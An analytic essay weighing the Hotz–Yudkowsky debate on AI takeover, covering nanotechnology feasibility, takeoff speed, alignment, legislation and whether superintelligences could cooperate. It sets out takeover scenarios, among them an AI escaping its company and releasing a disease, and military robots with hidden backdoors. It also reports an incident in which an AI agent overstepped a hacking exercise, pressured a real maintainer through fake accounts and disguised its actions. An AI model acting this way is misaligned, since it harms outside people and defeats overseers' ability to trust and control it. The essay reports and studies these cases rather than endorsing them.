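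Building two such chains side by side takes four operations, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84%, which gives about a 70% chance of getting all eight atoms right. A solid piece of diamond the size of a bacterium contains nearly 2 × 10^11 atoms. One tool placing a pair every second would need about 2,800 years to build it, and at 97% reliability it would probably make its first mistake within a minute. A nanofactory would need vast numbers of tools working in parallel, far lower error rates and a way to correct mistakes. The Ottawa team also works on silicon, at 4 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum, and so far uses diamondoid only in the tool, not in what it builds.

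So the first stage of the old plan has succeeded, but on a different material, and the second stage has barely begun. Still, titotal's complaint that depositing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard is now out of date.

### Design without experiments

Hotz cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of an AI that learned from data and did not reason from first principles. When he later said that AlphaFold had relied on past data, Yudkowsky replied that it had relied *only* on past data and had needed no new experiments.

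Both were right, but where the data came from matters more than their disagreement. DeepMind could train AlphaFold on some 170,000 protein structures because experimenters had spent half a century working them out. Diamondoid chemistry has no comparable dataset. The two main 2026 papers on placing and removing atoms report the outcomes of about 700 attempts, all by one company and all on silicon, and the company treats the underlying data as its intellectual property.

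An AI could try to make up for this by calculating its own data from quantum mechanics. Exact calculations are far too slow for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations, and the Ottawa experiments suggest where those fall short. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same germanium tool on bare silicon. They calculated that the bond the tool must break is 0.03 electronvolts stronger than the one it must leave intact. Chemists consider an error of 0.04 electronvolts very good, so a calculation like this can't reliably predict which bond will break. In practice, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts (54%). On the prepared surface that Cowie and colleagues used, the calculated energies were again nearly equal, but the right bond broke over 90% of the time.

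The same experiments also give Yudkowsky some support. Blue and colleagues wanted another tool that would pull silicon atoms out and never leave carbon behind. They reasoned that replacing the germanium with a carbon atom would make the tool hold on more tightly, by about 0.3 electronvolts by their figures. With that change and shorter legs, the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. A designer who can't calculate exactly can leave a wide margin instead. Engineers build bridges this way without knowing the strength of every bolt, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it.

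But a nanofactory would need a great many reactions with wide margins, as well as moving parts, a power supply and a way to bring in materials. It would also have to avoid problems that nobody has thought to simulate. Moriarty's team learned things about diamond from ten months of blurred pictures that they had not learned from years of theory. With anything like present methods, a design made without experiments of its own therefore looks very unlikely to work the first time. Hotz's conclusion is well supported here, though his reason should be that designs are hard to check, not that there are so many of them. He hasn't shown that the task would still be impossible with better methods, and a superintelligence that could run experiments would not need to get the design right the first time.

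### Building them quickly

The field's slow history is weaker evidence about an AI's pace than it may seem. One experimental team spent ten months on diamond, and the collaboration never had the money it wanted. Kokotajlo made this point to titotal, saying his question was whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years, not how long human scientists would take at their present rate. He thought the superintelligences would have plenty of clever ideas, so the limit would be either compute for simulations or data from experiments. He put the odds of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but at only about 5% that it would be diamondoid, because a good material might take far less research than the best one.

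titotal expected experiments to be the limit, and described a dilemma for an AI that works in secret. If it relies on people in a laboratory, it has to go at their pace. If it wants to do without them, someone must first build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years and would need people anyway. Kokotajlo answered that people who merely carry out an AI's instructions could work faster than researchers who have to think of the next step themselves, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two. But he was assuming a whole nation of willing helpers and no need for secrecy. titotal doubted that everyone in such a nation would keep quiet.

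Moriarty had suggested that machine learning could take over two of the slowest parts of the work, preparing microscope tips and positioning single atoms. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have now developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). This could save many hours at the microscope, but it would not make parts arrive sooner or keep a careless colleague from contaminating the samples, which was titotal's example of a problem that no AI could yet diagnose.

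The mail-order proteins in Yudkowsky's scenario would avoid some of these delays, since an AI wouldn't have to spend years building a workshop. Drexler had also proposed proteins as a first step. But titotal couldn't see how a soft, wobbling protein machine would place atoms on diamond better than a computer-controlled microscope does, or how it would stop the tools from sticking to each other. An AI could avoid the problem by using only proteins, but then it couldn't build with diamond.

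Very capable AIs doing open research for a few years, with laboratories and human help, might well produce impressive molecular machines. A secret project that succeeds within weeks is much less plausible. Kokotajlo himself thought that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or more, they would probably have better ways to take over the world.

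## Whether takeover needs speed or nanotechnology

About an hour into the debate, Hotz asked whether the end would involve diamond nanobots. Yudkowsky said that a real superintelligence would of course use nanotechnology, but that he might lose some listeners by saying so, and that they could ignore it because his conclusion didn't depend on it. His main argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will eventually build an AI whose abilities far exceed those of humanity and all its tools. This capability gap may take months or decades to open.
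2. An AI that far ahead would have some way to defeat humanity. Nanotechnology is one possibility among many.
3. It would go ahead, because it would not care whether we survived and because people could get in its way, above all by building a rival.

Yudkowsky believed that foom was likely, but also that the danger didn't depend on it. If Hotz had proved that takeoff would last thirty years, Yudkowsky would still have predicted disaster, only at a later date. Foom was therefore not a crux for him, and Hotz was wrong to take that for agreement.

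Yudkowsky had made the misunderstanding easier. When Hotz asked about AIs rewriting their own source code, Yudkowsky said he no longer talked about it because it strained people's credulity and he could do without it. When a speaker sets aside one claim after another, listeners may reasonably think he has given them up.

### Chains and alternatives

Hotz argued as if he were attacking a chain of necessary steps, where refuting any one step refutes the whole argument. The server-farm story he described at the start is such a chain, but Yudkowsky's second premise is a list of alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Suppose an AI has five independent routes to victory, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If Hotz shows that one route is impossible, the chance falls only to 59%.

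Takeover could still be unlikely even with several possible routes, though. Five routes with a 1% chance each give less than 5% in total. The routes may also share a weakness. If they all require months of physical experiments that people would notice, one good objection counts against every route. And the argument needs all three premises, so Hotz could defeat it by showing that no AI will get far enough ahead of everything else, however many routes would be open to an AI that did.

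Yudkowsky argues by analogy with chess that there must be a route to takeover. Nobody can predict a champion program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. The analogy is a good reason not to demand the exact plan, but a weaker reason to be sure of the result, because chess gives both sides the same pieces. A grandmaster with an extra queen will usually beat the best program. Humans start with the power stations, the factories and a population of eight billion, so the AI's advantage in ability has to outweigh a large disadvantage in resources.

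### Whether people can pool their abilities

The gap required also depends on what humanity can do together. Hotz said corporations and governments are already superintelligences, and that people survive among them. Yudkowsky replied that an outsider can often point out a corporation's mistakes, which shouldn't happen with a real superintelligence. Hotz answered that corporations do things no person could do alone.

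They then argued about a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves over the internet. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky said that no group of people, with any amount of practice, could beat Stockfish 15, a leading chess program. The ratings support him, since Stockfish scores about 3,500 on the lists that rank programs and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. Under the usual formula, a player that far behind should expect to score about 3 points in a hundred games, though the two scales are only loosely comparable.

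Chess favours Yudkowsky because the work of finding a good move is hard to divide. Fifty thousand people can't each do a small share of it, and a vote can lose the best idea. Building a chip factory divides well, and a large firm can do it far better than any individual. When Hotz pointed out that human brains had far more combined compute than machines (by sixteen doublings, on his estimate), Yudkowsky accepted the comparison but called it misleading, because people combine their thinking badly. He is right about problems that depend on one deep line of thought. A struggle over the world's infrastructure would involve both kinds of work, and Hotz's point is stronger for the kind that people can divide.

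Yudkowsky summed up his position by comparing people to planets. He said some AIs will be moons that help us, but others will be suns that work together against us, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. The real sun has more than 700 times the mass of everything orbiting it. The comparison is vivid, but it assumes a large gap in power between the hostile AIs and everyone else, whereas Hotz expected many actors of similar power.

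A slow takeoff makes it much harder for one AI to overpower all the others. Suppose the leading AI is always three months ahead of the next best. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is only 9% more capable than its rival, but if ability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. A slow takeoff doesn't help people keep up with the AIs, though, because people's abilities don't double at either pace.

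### What people could do with more time

Hotz concluded that slow AI progress protects us. Miessler restated Hotz's case as the hope that, if progress is slow enough, "we will also have AIs" and can use them to defend ourselves. That defense requires AIs that are on our side and nearly as capable as the most advanced ones, so it depends on progress in alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

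Hotz thought that time would let people solve that problem. Yudkowsky laughed and said that it wouldn't go that slowly, and that he had seen the people working on alignment and they were not going to solve it. Listeners had little reason to accept this judgement of his colleagues on his word. His better reply came near the end, when he compared schemes for playing AIs off against each other to designs for perpetual motion machines. An inventor can add gears until nobody can find the flaw, but the machine won't run if no gear supplies energy. Likewise, if none of the superintelligences wants people to be alive and free, no arrangement of them will keep people that way. This argument is persuasive if none of them wants that, but Hotz hoped that time would let someone build one that did.

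Hotz also thought that time would help politicians, who would reasonably ask whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away before doing anything. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would know when it was about to arrive. Events in the US since then partly support each of them. On 23 July 2026, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of the most advanced AI, seven weeks after its first discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* rightly treats this as fast. But in September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

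*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The strongest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, so people could act on the pace of progress, as Hotz hoped they would. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which would have meant June 2028 even if Congress had passed the draft that day. That would be soon enough if takeoff takes decades, but too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right.

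More time also helps only if someone is allowed to act in it. Hotz and Yudkowsky agreed that an international body controlling the world's AI chips sounded terrifying, though Yudkowsky would ask for one anyway. Hotz would not, so he was counting on having time for a political response while distrusting the strongest response available.

### Easier targets than us

Finally, Hotz suggested that an AI would go for Jupiter before it went for people. It might come back for us once it had taken the other planets and built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the sun, but he saw no reason to worry until then. Patel asked why the AI wouldn't kill him once it had finished with the easier targets. Hotz said that all this would be slow, and a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't work like that.

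Hotz's own growth rate partly supports both men's positions. Everything people have built so far weighs about 10^15 kilograms, and the Earth weighs 6 × 10^24. An industry that doubled in mass every two years would take about 65 years to grow from one to the other, so the problem might indeed fall to Hotz's grandchildren. But the industry would need only another 17 years to reach the mass of Jupiter, which is 318 times that of the Earth. Waste heat would probably slow this growth, but that would only postpone the problem.

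People might not have even that long. A shell that captured the sun's light would freeze the Earth even if its builder had nothing against us. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI would remove humanity first, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. That would give it a reason to deal with us before Jupiter, which can't build a competitor.

### Taking control and killing everyone

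An AI has taken control once people can no longer switch it off or stop it from achieving its goals. This requires much less than killing everyone, but the debaters often failed to distinguish the two. When they discussed pandemics, Hotz pointed out that Covid had not come close to killing everyone. Yudkowsky preferred not to explain how to kill all humans, but agreed that killing everyone with a disease would be difficult. Hotz said that humanity had been through worse and would be fine. Yudkowsky asked whether humanity had fought off waves of alien invasions, which Hotz thought unfair. The question was relevant because invaders, unlike a virus, can watch how people respond and change their plans.

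The concession weakens the case for one route to extinction, but it has little bearing on whether an AI could take control. Conquerors have often left most of a country's inhabitants alive because they wanted their labour. An AI without its own robots would also have reason to keep people alive for a while, because it would need them to run the power stations.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, describes a takeover in which extreme technology arrives near the end, when people have already lost. An AI called Sable first copies itself out of its company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and work. It holds off on making itself much smarter because it doesn't yet know how to build a successor that would keep its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares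 offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast.

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the book relies on a sudden jump in ability without properly defending it. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can learn from weaker systems along the way. The book's answer is that there must still be a first AI strong enough to win, and that methods tested only on weaker ones will have to work on it the first time. This is true at any speed. But when progress is slow, the last safe AI and the first dangerous one differ less, so what researchers learned from the safe one is more likely to apply. Without foom, Yudkowsky can still claim that AI could defeat us, but it is harder for him to be nearly certain that it will.

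*On George Hotz's doomcorp idea* paraphrases a challenge that Hotz has put to others. He asks people to imagine Doomcorp, a company whose goal is to end the world with AI, and to explain how it would do so within twenty years. Doomcorp has excellent researchers and can build an AI far more capable than GPT-4, and that AI may run the company itself.

One answer is that Doomcorp sells military robots. Countries have to buy them to keep up with their neighbours, and every robot contains a hidden way for the AI to take command. According to the post, Hotz would probably reply that countries would buy from several suppliers, whose robots would fight off Doomcorp's. The post then suggests that the AI could corrupt the other suppliers too, through bribed employees, hacking, or software that the suppliers use in their own products. This plan doesn't involve nanotechnology, and it takes twenty years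 rather than a weekend. But the rival suppliers would have AIs guarding their systems, so the plan works only if Doomcorp's AI is well ahead of theirs, which Hotz doubts.

### An AI that acted through people and software

An AI has already tried, on a small scale, to get at a target through other people's software. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment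 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

The incident does not show that an AI could take over anything. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs had mistakenly led them to think the exercise had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task, and there is no sign that it sought power.

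It may also have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in simulation. They added up to sixteen pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. A newer model, Opus 5.5, made no attacks, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test.

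This weakens the hope that time will solve alignment, because a model that answers correctly when questioned can look better aligned than it is. On the other hand, AISI caught the behaviour and changed its procedures, much as Miessler had hoped. He had argued that early failures would be "loud and visible" and would frighten people into acting, and he imagined new laws in force by the following Monday. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

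### Whether superintelligences could trust each other

Hotz's fallback argument was that superintelligences would be too busy betraying each other to combine against us. He compared their situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences would find a way to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which he wrote with Bárász, Christiano and others, studies programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which holds that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement. If the system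 could prove that both FairBots cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot cooperates when it finds that proof. Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that similar programs can cooperate in this way with limited computing time.

Hotz knew of this work and was 99% sure that it would not carry over to complex systems in the real world. He doubted that practical AIs could prove such things about each other, and said that showing a rival his source code would be "the last thing I want to do". The AIs could send simple, readable programs to negotiate for them, but each would still need a reason to believe that the other would honour the result. Hotz therefore has a good case against guaranteed cooperation but a much weaker one against cooperation in general,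 since people form alliances without proofs, and agents with the same goal have no dilemma to solve. In the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that even total distrust between AIs would not make them friendly to humans. Near the end, Patel asked why any of this would save us, and Hotz, who pictured AIs endlessly fighting each other over resources, had no good answer. Such a war could harm people even if neither side were hostile to them, because each side would want the power stations that people depend on.
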